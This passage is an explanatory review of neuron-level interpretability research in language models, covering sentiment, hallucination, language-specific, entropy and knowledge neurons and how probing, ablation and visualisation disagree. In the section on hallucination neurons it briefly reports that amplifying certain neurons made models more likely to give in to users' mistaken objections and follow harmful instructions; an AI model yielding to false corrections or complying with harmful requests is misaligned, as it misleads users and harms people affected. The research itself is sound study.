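Individual MLP neurons still affect the sentiment value. As with a token's logit, each neuron changes it by the neuron's activation times the dot product of its output vector and v. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) uses the same product to break emotion directions down into contributions from neurons. In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found a few neurons whose output vectors aligned unusually closely with the sentiment direction, and several had narrow triggers. One activates on "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate", and another on words like "however" after something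 negative. These neurons seem to adjust the sentiment value in particular contexts, whereas the LSTM unit tracked it throughout a review. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal.

It isn't clear why sentiment was so concentrated in the LSTM. Radford and colleagues suggest that its gates may make features more likely to line up with individual units. They also point out that sentiment is very useful for predicting the text of reviews. The transformers had a different architecture and more varied training text, so comparing them with the LSTM can't separate these explanations.

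Even a good sentiment direction doesn't contain all the sentiment information in a transformer. Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, derived one from Qwen3-4B's activations on paraphrases of nine emotional stories. The direction alone separated positive from negative SST sentences with an AUROC of 0.832. A probe on all the activations reached 0.909, and still reached 0.907 when retrained after the researchers removed the direction. As with Donnelly and Roegiest's deletions, the retrained probe found nearly all the information elsewhere, so the test doesn't show how much the model itself relies on the direction.

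Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, tested whether sentiment can be read from emotion directions in two small Qwen2.5 models, and whether the models use those directions. They derived directions for eight emotions, including joy and anger, from a separate dataset. Probes that used only the models' activity along these eight directions classified the sentiment of tweets with 88.66% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.70% in the larger one. Removing that activity lowered accuracy by only 2.39 and 1.10 points more than equally large changes in random directions. On SST, the extra losses were under 0.7 points and not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

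The intervention was much milder than the one in Pythia. Khan and colleagues changed a single layer and scaled the removal to match the size of the random removal, so later layers could still use whatever remained. The models may therefore depend on these directions more than a loss of 1 or 2 points suggests.

### Recent cases of one or a few neurons solving a task

The same test has worked outside ordinary text. *BARTSmiles* (2022) applied L1 probes to a model trained on written descriptions of molecules. The best single unit predicted the labels of a subtask of ClinTox, a drug-toxicity benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.77, while seven units together reached 0.987. The gap in performance between one unit and a small group was larger than for the sentiment unit on IMDB.

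The hallucination studies also needed several neurons. Gao and colleagues' probe of roughly ten neurons in Llama 3.1 8B identified false answers to trivia questions with 70.1% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for the same number of random neurons. Cavus and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.974 on biomedical questions with eight neurons in Gemma 3 4B. They reached 0.612 with only two neurons in a medical version of that model answering general questions.

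*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies a small transformer trained to predict the rank of elliptic curves, a measure of how rich an equation's set of rational solutions is. A few neurons together did barely better than chance, but adding one more raised the AUROC to 0.883. This isn't a transfer test, because the model was trained on the same task. The ten neurons with the largest effective weights on the answer were all outside the 100 that best distinguished the ranks, so a neuron's output weights can be a bad guide to what it contains.

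Arora and colleagues list several MLP neurons with an AUROC of exactly 1 or 0 on a task involving different languages, with English as the target. Both scores are perfect, because a 0 only means the sign is reversed. The neurons' automatic descriptions don't mention English. One refers to "tokens that follow a specific format", and another to the word "that" in definitions.

When there are many neurons and few examples, some neurons can get a perfect score by chance. Suppose a test has ten English prompts and ten in other languages. A neuron with random values has about a 1 in 92,000 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, with either group having the higher values. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so if their values were random and independent, we would expect about five to separate the groups perfectly. Researchers can rule out chance by choosing the neuron and its threshold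 on one set of examples and measuring its accuracy on another.

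## Finding task-relevant neurons with probes and tracking them across domains

An L1 penalty, like the one used to find the sentiment neuron, pushes a probe to use few neurons, so the number it keeps is a poor guide to how many encode a property. Researchers who want to rank all of a model's neurons, or find out how many a task needs, use a different penalty or limit the number of neurons directly. Either way, the result comes from one dataset, and a neuron that predicts a label there may do something else on other text.

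### Ranking neurons with an elastic-net probe

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues used a penalty called the elastic net in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* Their probe predicts a label for each word, such as its part of speech, from the values of a network's neurons. Training minimises

−Σ_i log P(l_i | x_i) + λ₁ Σ |θ| + λ₂ Σ θ²

Here l_i is the correct label for word i, x_i contains the neurons' values at that word, and θ contains the probe's weights, one for each pair of neuron and label.

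The squared term matters when neurons carry the same information. Suppose two neurons always have equal values and the probe must put a total weight of 1 on them. The L1 penalty is 1 however the probe divides that weight. The squared penalty is 1 if all the weight is on one neuron, but 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 if it is split equally. An elastic-net probe therefore tends to keep both neurons, while the L1 term still removes neurons that contribute little.

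The researchers rank neurons by first sorting them for each label by the absolute size of their weights. They take the neurons that make up a small percentage of the total weight, then gradually raise the percentage and add new neurons to the list as they appear. This gives a high rank to a neuron that matters for only one label. But weights are comparable only if the neurons have similar ranges, because a neuron with values ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect.

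The researchers tested the method on LSTMs trained either to translate or to predict the next word. In an English translation model, a probe on all the neurons identified parts of speech with 93.5% accuracy. Accuracy was 69.8% when they kept only the top 10% of neurons and set the rest to zero, and 15.8% when they kept only the bottom 10%. When they retrained the probe on each group, the scores rose to 89.1% and 80.6%. The ranking is informative, but even the lowest-ranked tenth of the neurons is enough for a fairly good probe.

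Some properties needed far fewer neurons than others. Nouns and verbs needed several dozen, the end of a sentence fewer than ten, and the names of months only a couple. The ten words that most activated one "month" neuron were nine months and "presidential".

These accuracies are less impressive next to a simple baseline. Giving every word its most common tag, without using the network's activations, scored 91.6% on the English task. On French parts of speech, the baseline scored 92.8%, beating the probe on the next-word model, which scored 92.4%. A probe could therefore do well mostly by recognising words and learning their usual tags from its own training data.

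### Control tasks

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and uses that label every time the word appears. If the random label for "dog" is 7, for example, every "dog" in the data is a 7. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word goes with which label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

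selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues used this measure in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*. They studied BERT, XLNet (another transformer), and recurrent and transformer versions of ELMo. For each task, they ranked the neurons with an elastic-net probe, then retrained the probe on more and more of the top neurons until its accuracy was within about half a point of the full probe's.

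The table shows the results for BERT, which has 9,984 neurons, counting every coordinate of every layer's output. Semantic tagging labels a word's type of meaning, such as a location, and chunking groups words into phrases. Supertagging gives each word a detailed label for how it combines with its neighbours.

| Task | Neurons kept | Real task: all neurons / kept neurons | Control task: all neurons / kept neurons |
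|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 400 | 96.0% / 95.9% | 81.6% / 64.2% |
| Semantic tagging | 400 | 92.1% / 92.1% | 86.3% / 65.0% |
| Chunking | 1,000 | 95.0% / 95.0% | 78.7% / 65.8% |
| Supertagging | 1,500 | 92.2% / 92.4% | 84.8% / 77.3% |

With all the neurons available, the probe reached 79% to 86% accuracy on a control task with random labels, so a score of 96% on the real task is weaker evidence than it looks. Using fewer neurons hardly changed accuracy on the real task but greatly reduced it on the control task. Part of that drop is unsurprising because the researchers chose the neurons for the real task. A stricter comparison would also test the control task with its own best 400 neurons.

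The ranking also helped much less on some tasks than on others. When the researchers set 80% of BERT's neurons to zero without retraining the probe, keeping the top-ranked 20% scored 90.2% on part-of-speech tagging, compared with 28.5% for a random 20%. On supertagging, the scores were much closer, at 75.1% and 71.1%. The researchers conclude that information for complex tasks is spread redundantly across the network.

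They also counted how many top neurons came from each layer. In most of the models, the top neurons for parts of speech and semantic tags came mainly from lower layers and those for supertags from the last ones, while BERT's came from all its layers. The researchers consider this a sharper comparison than training a separate probe for each layer, because a single probe could use every layer at once. Earlier work with separate probes had found that layers 1, 2 and 3 of the transformer ELMo were almost equally good for parts of speech, whereas the joint probe clearly favoured layer 1. But the near-equal scores mean that layers 2 and 3 also contain the information, so the joint probe's reliance on layer 1 doesn't show that it is the only good source.

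### Probes that can use only k neurons

A k-sparse probe is trained to minimise classification error with at most k nonzero weights, which limits it to k neurons. With k = 1, training searches for the single neuron that best predicts a property.

Choosing the neurons is difficult because a layer with 8,192 neurons has about 34 million possible pairs and 92 billion possible sets of three. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, compared several shortcuts. The simplest ranks neurons by the difference between their average values on the two classes. Another, adaptive thresholding, trains a probe, keeps the neurons with the largest weights, and repeats, keeping fewer neurons each time. For small sets, an optimisation algorithm can find a set and prove that no other is better. But the researchers ran it only on the neurons with the largest differences in average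 value, so the proof doesn't cover the others.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* searched for more than 100 properties in the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The properties included the language of a text, parts of speech, two-word phrases and facts about people. Some individual neurons matched a property very closely. One in the 1-billion-parameter model responded to the word "return" only in code written in the programming language Go. Ablating a French neuron in the smallest model raised its prediction loss on French text by 8% and hardly affected other languages. In the largest model, which has over 40 times as many neurons, ablating a French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

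Single neurons for programming languages and for facts about people tended to become better predictors in larger models, while those for parts of speech and two-word phrases changed little. For some properties, a single neuron may become a worse predictor as a model grows. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

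A neuron can score very well on a test set because of how the examples were chosen. The researchers found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95 on the test set. On a wider range of text, less than half of its activations were on titles, and most of the rest were on section headings. The test set had compared titles with other words chosen at random, very few of which were in headings. Similarly, a neuron that picked out the names of hockey players responded to Canadian topics more generally.

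Individual neurons were even less specific to two-word phrases. For "social security", probing identified neurons that activated on the phrase but mostly not on either word in other combinations. On a larger corpus, the same neurons also activated on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. Adding the activations of three of these neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else, because each neuron responded to different unrelated phrases.

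A jump in accuracy between k = 1 and k = 3 can also come from neurons that each have a single clear meaning, rather than from polysemantic neurons combining in this way. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of living female footballers. A model could have one neuron for living people, one for women and one for footballers. The three together would identify the group, though none would alone.

### Following a neuron from Wikipedia to film reviews

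The paper-title neuron shows why a researcher might want to compare a neuron's behaviour across datasets without first choosing a label. *TX-Ray* (Rethmeier, Saxena and Augenstein, 2020) did this by describing each neuron with a probability distribution over words.

They run a corpus through the network and, at every token, record only the most active neuron in the layer and its activation. This gives each neuron a list of the tokens on which it was the most active. For each token in the list, they average the neuron's recorded activations, then divide each average by the sum of the averages to get probabilities that add up to 1. How often a token occurs doesn't affect its probability. If a neuron's list contains only "no" and "suspense", with an average activation of 0.5 on each, both get a probability of 0.5, even if "no" appeared a thousand times and "suspense" once.

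To compare a neuron's distributions p and q on two corpora, the researchers use the Hellinger distance:

H(p, q) = (1/√2) × √[Σ_k (√p_k − √q_k)²]

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. If a neuron's distribution is 0.8 on "no" and 0.2 on "but" in one corpus, and 0.5 on each in another, the distance is about 0.23.

Rethmeier and colleagues trained an LSTM with 1,500 neurons to predict the next word in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then ran it on IMDB film reviews without further training. Of its neurons, 1,323 were the most active for at least one token in each corpus, almost as many as the 1,335 that met the same condition in two consecutive rounds of training on Wikipedia.

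The researchers describe this as broad transfer, but a neuron can remain active and still change its role. The count of 1,323 includes both neuron 637 and neuron 1360. Neuron 637 was the most active on only one or two words in each corpus, and the words differed between corpora. Neuron 1360, by contrast, kept "no" among its main words and added "but" in the film reviews, which could be useful for judging sentiment.

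The Hellinger distance distinguishes these two cases, but it depends on exact words. If a neuron responded to "dull" on Wikipedia and "boring" in reviews, its distance would be 1, the same as if it had switched from "dull" to an unrelated word like "Tuesday". A large distance may therefore reflect a change in vocabulary rather than in the neuron's role.

Next, the researchers trained the network to classify the reviews as positive or negative, and it reached an F1 score of about 80%. Only 675 neurons were the most active on some token both before and after this training. Another 85 were the most active on some token only after it, and the remaining 740 were not the most active on any token afterwards. The researchers then removed various groups of neurons. The table gives the change relative to the original F1 score, so a fall from 80 to 77 is −3.75%.

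| Neurons removed | Training reviews | Test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The 740 that were never the most active | +3.65% | +2.80% |
| 20 with the least recorded activation | −3.79% | 0.00% |
| 20 with the most recorded activation | −4.99% | −1.43% |
| The 85 new ones | −3.71% | −3.87% |

The network did better without almost half of its neurons, and the new neurons mattered more on the test reviews than the 20 with the most recorded activation. But the experiment had no control with random neurons, so we don't know how unusual these changes are. The 20 least active neurons are a puzzle, because they accounted for only 0.004% of the recorded activation. The researchers conclude that these neurons had overfitted to the training reviews. The neurons may also have been more active than recorded, because the method records a neuron's activation only when that neuron is the most active. In the 2019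 version of *TX-Ray*, the researchers call this a strong assumption for LSTMs, in which many units are active at once.

### Hallucination neurons outside trivia

Gao and colleagues tested whether the neurons that predict false answers to trivia questions, which they call H-Neurons, also work on other questions. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. At each token, they measured every MLP neuron's contribution as

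‖h_j w_j‖ / ‖MLP(x)‖

This is the length of what neuron j adds to the residual stream divided by the length of the whole layer's output. Because a length is never negative, the measure doesn't show whether a gated neuron is adding its output vector or subtracting it. An L1 probe was trained to distinguish the words that give a false answer from correct answers and from the surrounding words in either kind of response.

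The researchers trained the probe only on TriviaQA and tested it on general questions from NQ-Open, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with an invented name. The table compares the probe's accuracy with that of a probe on the same number of random neurons.

| Model | TriviaQA: H-Neurons / random | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
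| Mistral 7B | 78.4% / 61.7% | 71.5% / 56.1% | 75.5% / 59.4% | 91.1% / 80.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0% / 61.1% | 71.3% / 56.8% | 69.5% / 52.8% | 86.6% / 57.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% / 62.0% | 70.7% / 59.7% | 71.0% / 56.0% | 71.9% / 56.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% / 65.2% | 68.6% / 58.5% | 72.0% / 61.8% | 95.9% / 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% / 56.1% | 63.3% / 53.0% | 66.0% / 52.9% | 43.1% / 50.6% |
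| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% / 68.4% | 67.2% / 58.9% | 74.3% / 66.9% | 96.7% / 69.6% |

The advantage over random neurons carried over to biomedical questions in every model, although the probe was not trained on any. On questions about invented things, the advantage disappeared in Llama 3.1 8B, where the probe did worse than guessing. The high scores on these questions may also have a simpler explanation than the neurons carrying a general sign of falsehood. A question about something that doesn't exist has no correct answer, so the model can avoid a hallucination only by declining or questioning the premise. A probe could do well by distinguishing those responses from ordinary answers.

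In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) reached a much less favourable result. They trained probes on each of six datasets and tested every probe on all six, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.563 on the others, not far above chance. They conclude that hallucination has no universal signature and that different kinds of knowledge involve different neurons.

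However, their datasets differ in more than subject. One consists of trivia questions, but others require the model to choose a legal holding, judge the sentiment of financial news, make a moral judgement or find security flaws in code. Vaddi and Vaddi count any wrong answer as a hallucination. When there are only a few possible answers, a probe can learn a shortcut. For example, if a model answers "positive" too often, a neuron that tracks that answer will predict the model's mistakes on that dataset but not on the next. The code task is a poor test of transfer, because even probes trained on it reached only 0.585.

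The two studies are therefore compatible. Probes seem to transfer between subjects when the task is still to answer a short factual question, and to transfer poorly when the task changes. Cavus and colleagues add some support for transfer between subjects. They found that in Gemma 3 4B, probes trained on any one of TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open did better than chance on the other two.

A probe can transfer between datasets even if each dataset yields a different list of neurons. Cavus and colleagues selected ten neurons on TriviaQA and eight on BioASQ. Four neurons were on both lists, far more than chance would produce. TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one neuron, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. They measured overlap as the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either list, which gives 4/14, or 0.29, for TriviaQA and BioASQ. But when they resampled the TriviaQA training examples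 and repeated the selection, the average overlap was only 0.47. Much of the difference between datasets may therefore come from the instability of L1 selection rather than a change in what the neurons do.

The evidence on what these neurons do is also mixed. Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by up to 3 and found that models generally became more likely to accept false premises, give in to a user's mistaken objections and follow harmful instructions. They suggest that the neurons promote compliance in general, and that false answers are one result. Cavus and colleagues found that setting nine of the neurons in Gemma 3 4B to zero lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, although we might expect accuracy to rise if the neurons promote false answers. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%.

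### Neurons for particular languages

Changing the language of a text is a more drastic change of data, and many studies have looked for neurons that respond to only one. A common method calculates how often a neuron's activation is above zero in each language, divides these rates by their sum to get shares P_l, and takes the entropy:

LAPE = −Σ_l P_l log P_l

A neuron that is active in only one language scores 0, and low scores mark language-specific neurons. With two languages, the maximum score is 0.69, which occurs when the neuron is equally active in both. A neuron that is active on 30% of French text and 10% of Hindi text has shares of 0.75 and 0.25 and scores 0.56. Rates of 3% and 1% would also give 0.56, because the score doesn't measure how often the neuron is active overall.

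Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, asked whether language-specific neurons could help a model do a task in a language for which it has no training examples. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo on English examples, then tested them in other languages while fixing the neurons specific to each language at a value such as their average or 90th percentile activation on Wikipedia articles in that language.

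One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Fixing Llama's language-specific neurons at their average values changed accuracy from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi, from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu and from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese. The effects were larger but inconsistent when the task was to answer questions about a passage. In Chinese, the share of answers that matched exactly fell from 56% to 10% with one method of choosing neurons and rose to 61% with another. Training only the language-specific neurons didn't help either, and worked about as well as training random ones.

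Mondal and colleagues suggest that the neurons are polysemantic, so overwriting them destroys information that the task needs. This is plausible, because fixing neurons at their averages is mean ablation. The intervention may also supply information the model already has, since a Hindi passage is enough to identify the language. The result counts against a simple way of improving a model, but it doesn't show that these neurons are unimportant for processing their languages. Setting them to zero made the models clearly worse at predicting text. The researchers report no comparable effect on the tasks, which is true of the sentence task. But on the question task, it cut Llama's exact matches in Hindi from 38% to 23%.

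Neurons that help a model carry knowledge between languages may not be specific to one language. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) looks for neurons that languages share and examines whether they can support this transfer. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) identifies neurons that move a model's internal state between regions associated with different languages. Some of these neurons are language-specific, but many are not, and a search for neurons active in only one language would miss them.

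In *Lost in Activations*, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) counted the neurons shared across languages and those specific to one language in a model that recognises emotions. They used a version of XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, trained on English sentences labelled with emotions, and ran it on Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian. They treated each of the 768 coordinates of one late layer's sentence vector as a neuron. After standardising the values within each language, they called a neuron "polyglot" if its activation for some emotion was above 0.5 in all four languages, and "monolingual" if it was high in only one. About 15% of the emotion-sensitive neurons were polyglot and 35% were monolingual.

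These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. A neuron with values of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 is not polyglot, although it behaves almost the same way in every language. The correlations between languages, which need no cut-off, suggest much more agreement, with 0.94 between Dutch and Slovenian and 0.77 between Arabic and Dutch. The model was also not very good at the task, with average F1 scores between 0.35 and 0.44. Singh and colleagues didn't ablate any neurons and say that future work should test whether the polyglot ones are necessary.

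### Neurons that reappear in retrained models

In the cases so far, the model has stayed the same or been trained further, so a researcher can find the same neuron again by its position. This works even after fairly extensive changes. Gao and colleagues trained their probes on chat models and applied them to the base models those chat models were built from. The probes predicted false answers better than chance in all six models.

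Two models trained from scratch have no such correspondence. Reordering the neurons in an MLP layer, along with their input and output weights, doesn't change the function the model computes, so neuron 5 in one model has no particular connection with neuron 5 in another. To match neurons, researchers run both models on the same text and look for pairs whose activations rise and fall together.

Dalvi and colleagues scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in two models trained on other parts of their data. The top neurons included some that respond to a word's position, which the elastic-net probe had also found. Fewer than 10% of the top 50 also appeared in the top 50 when they ranked neurons by statistics from a single model, such as how much their values vary. Because the score counts only positive correlations, a neuron would not match a counterpart with its sign reversed,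 which is how the sentiment neuron reappeared in two retrained networks.

In transformers, close matches between neurons in different models seem to be uncommon. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared five GPT-2 models with different random starting weights, using 100 million tokens of text. Only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs across the models. Most of these neurons had a clear interpretation, which suggests that training tends to produce them for a reason. For the other 95% or more, a description of a neuron in one model may not fit any neuron in another, even if both models contain the same information. A 2020 comparison of different architectures, cited by Durrani and colleagues, found a similar pattern in which the overall representations were alike but the individual neurons differed.

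## Where visualisation, ablation and probing disagree

A neuron can pass a probing test perfectly and fail an ablation test completely, or the reverse, and both results can be correct.

### Two small networks

Suppose a network has to output a label that is 0 or 1 equally often. Its neurons c and d both copy the label, and

output = 0 × c + 1 × d

A probe on neuron c predicts the label with 100% accuracy, and all of c's top-activating examples have the label 1. But c's output weight is zero, so ablating it leaves the network's accuracy at 100%. Neuron c isn't a backup for d either, because ablating d reduces accuracy to 50% even though c still encodes the label.

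Now suppose another network has neurons a and b, which copy two independent random bits. Its task is to output 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1, a function that logicians call XOR:

output = a + b − 2ab

| a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 half of the time whether a is 1 or 0, so a probe on a alone gets 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. The same is true of a probe on b. But if we set a to zero, the output becomes b, which is correct only when a was already zero, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Setting a to its average of 0.5 is just as damaging, because the output is then 0.5 whatever b is.

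A probe can fail even when it is given both neurons. Logistic regression would give each a weight of zero, because neither is correlated with the output, and its accuracy would stay at 50%. A probe that can multiply a by b would reach 100%. The top-activating examples would correctly show that a responds to the first bit, but not that the network compares it with the second.

Rankings of real neurons can disagree for the same reasons. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranks coordinates of attention-head outputs in two ways. One ranking uses the fall in the right answer's log probability when a coordinate is set to zero. The other uses information gain:

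IG = H(Y) − Σ_k P(k) H(Y | k)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about a label, and k is the one of eight bins that contains the coordinate's value. Neuron c would have the maximum information gain of 1 bit and no ablation effect, while neuron a would have no information gain and a large ablation effect.

Probing and ablation can also disagree about whole representations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues, who removed the information a probe had detected and then measured the model's behaviour. They found that a probe's accuracy did not necessarily correlate with how much the model's behaviour depended on that information.

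### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

Researchers often use a probe to rank neurons, then test the ranking by giving the same probe only the top k neurons. A high score might come from a good ranking or just from a good probe. Antverg and Belinkov separated these explanations by combining two probes with three rankings of the coordinates in multilingual BERT's word representations.

The Linear ranking uses the weights of a linear probe. The Gaussian ranking assumes that a neuron's values follow a bell curve for each label, and repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves the predictions. The Probeless ranking needs no classifier. It scores each neuron by

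r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

where q(z) is the neuron's average value on words with label z, and the sum covers all pairs of labels.

The researchers tested each ranking in its normal and reversed order, along with a random ranking, on 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In almost half of these, the normal rankings did better than the random one and the reversed rankings did worst, as expected. In the rest, one probe was so much better that it could outperform the other with a random or reversed ranking, even when the other probe used its own best neurons.

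The Gaussian probe usually won in this way on parts of speech, but it was less selective on control tasks, which suggests that it was memorising the labels of particular words. On other properties, few neurons' values followed a bell curve, and the Gaussian probe sometimes did worse than always guessing the most common label. Neither result is much evidence for or against the ranking.

To see which neurons the model uses, Antverg and Belinkov shifted the top-ranked ones towards another label:

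h ← h + α(q(z′) − q(z))

The multiplier α was 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and fell to 0 for the lowest. A change counted as successful if the model predicted the same word with a different value of the property. For tense, changing "makes" to "made" was a success, but changing it to "prepared" was not.

The table shows the success rate in the last layer at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons changed in brackets.

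| Property | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

This nearly reverses the probing results, where the Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of neurons and Probeless usually did worse than the other two. But the comparison favours Probeless, because the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its averages, and Probeless selects the neurons with the largest difference. A multiplier of 8 also pushes the top neurons far past their usual values. In another multilingual model, XLM-R, Linear and Probeless were jointly best.

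The type of intervention mattered even more than the ranking. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons made 49% of predictions wrong, including 37% that changed only the gender. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero made 1% wrong and never changed only the gender. Zeroing probably leaves enough gender information in the other 718 neurons for the model to predict correctly, whereas shifting, like counterfactual ablation, also pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

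### Neurons that change confidence but not the word

Some neurons affect the output in important ways that have little to do with particular words. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the final MLP layer. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is confident in one.

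Entropy neurons have unusually large output vectors but barely change any token's logit directly. In GPT-2 small, the last linear step turns a 768-dimensional vector into 50,257 logits, and about 12 of those dimensions have almost no effect on its output. The entropy neurons write almost entirely to these dimensions.

Neurons that write in directions with no direct effect on the logits still affect them through the final normalisation, the rescaling step that also contributes to self-repair. Their output lengthens the residual stream, so the normalisation shrinks everything else in it. Suppose the stream has length 10 and three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. A neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 in such a direction, at right angles to the rest of the stream. The new length is √(10² + 17.3²), or about 20, so the normalisation halves the logits to 2, 1 and 0. The top token's probability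 falls from 86.7% to 66.5%, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed neurons at their average values and measured the change in prediction loss. They then repeated the test while holding the normalisation's divisor at its original value. This made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but it removed a substantial part of the change in loss for six entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it. They also found similar neurons in other models, including Llama 2 7B.

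In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing each normalisation's changing divisor with a constant. This only slightly worsened predictions on most text, and the entropy neurons in the resulting models were inactive. The researchers also tested the common practice of estimating a component's direct effect on the logits as if the divisor were fixed. These estimates were exact once the normalisation was removed, but for attention heads in the original GPT-2 small they were wrong by about half the size of the true effect on average.

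One entropy neuron in GPT-2 small, number 2378 in the last layer, makes the model less confident when it continues repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again, and stopped the neuron's activation from exceeding its average on the first copy. The entropy of the model's predictions on the second copy fell by up to 70%. Top-activating examples wouldn't reveal this role. They would show that the neuron becomes much more active when a passage repeats, and a reader might call it a repetition neuron and guess that it helps the model continue the repeated text.

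A list of the tokens the neuron promotes would be misleading, because its direct effects on them are tiny. An ablation test that measures accuracy could miss the neuron's effect, since the most likely token rarely changes. The average loss can also hide part of the effect, because the neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right but lowers it when the model is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues avoided this problem in their main test by averaging the absolute change in loss.

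Entropy neurons don't explain every difference in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that these neurons were nearly the same in base models and the assistants trained from them, although the models' confidence differed.

### The case for knowledge neurons

The longest-running dispute of this kind concerns whether a few neurons can store a fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, gave BERT prompts with a missing word, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They scored each MLP neuron by

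score = w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

Here w is the neuron's normal activation, P(v) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is v, and P′ is the gradient of P. For a single neuron, this integral equals P(w) − P(0). If the right answer has a probability of 0.30 normally and 0.24 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.06. The score as defined is therefore the effect of zero ablation, and it misses redundant neurons for the same reason zero ablation does.

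For each prompt, the researchers kept neurons that scored at least 20% as high as the top one. From these, they kept only neurons that recurred across many wordings of the same fact, to remove those that respond to grammar or particular words. They adjusted how often a neuron had to recur until each type of fact averaged two to five neurons per fact. The overall average of 4.13 is therefore partly a result of the procedure and doesn't measure how many neurons BERT uses for a fact.

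Setting these neurons to zero lowered the right answer's probability by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. For neurons chosen only because they were highly active, each change lowered it by less than 2%. The researchers had chosen the first group using scores that already measured the effect of zeroing each neuron, so that result isn't surprising. The effect of doubling is better evidence because they hadn't used it to choose the neurons.

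They also tested the neurons on text from the web, with the answer hidden. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on passages that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, but only 0.019 on passages collected for the first half alone. The two neurons for Ireland's capital responded most strongly to a passage describing Dublin as "the capital and largest city of Ireland" and much less to one calling it an "iconic destination".

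Dai and colleagues edited facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the neurons' output vectors and adding eight times the new answer's. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. Removing the output vectors of 20 neurons associated with birthplaces roughly doubled BERT's perplexity on birthplaces, so it predicted them much less well, but raised its perplexity on other types of fact by only 1.1%.

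### Facts or word patterns?

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. They looked for neurons that help BERT choose between singular determiners ("this", "that") and plural ones ("these", "those"), and found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural. The plural neuron appeared in the results for every noun paired with "these" or "those".

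This shows that the method isn't specific to facts. Its formula selects neurons that raise the probability of whatever word the researcher chooses as the answer.

Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "these", "both" and "several" less likely. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which occurs more often with plural nouns but is also grammatical with singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons encode patterns of words that occur together rather than grammatical rules or facts.

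They also point out that a change in probability often isn't enough to change the answer. In the grammar tests, zeroing the neurons changed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. For facts, they cite tests of knowledge-neuron editing on two other models, in which the edit produced the intended answer 1.66% to 47.86% of the time.

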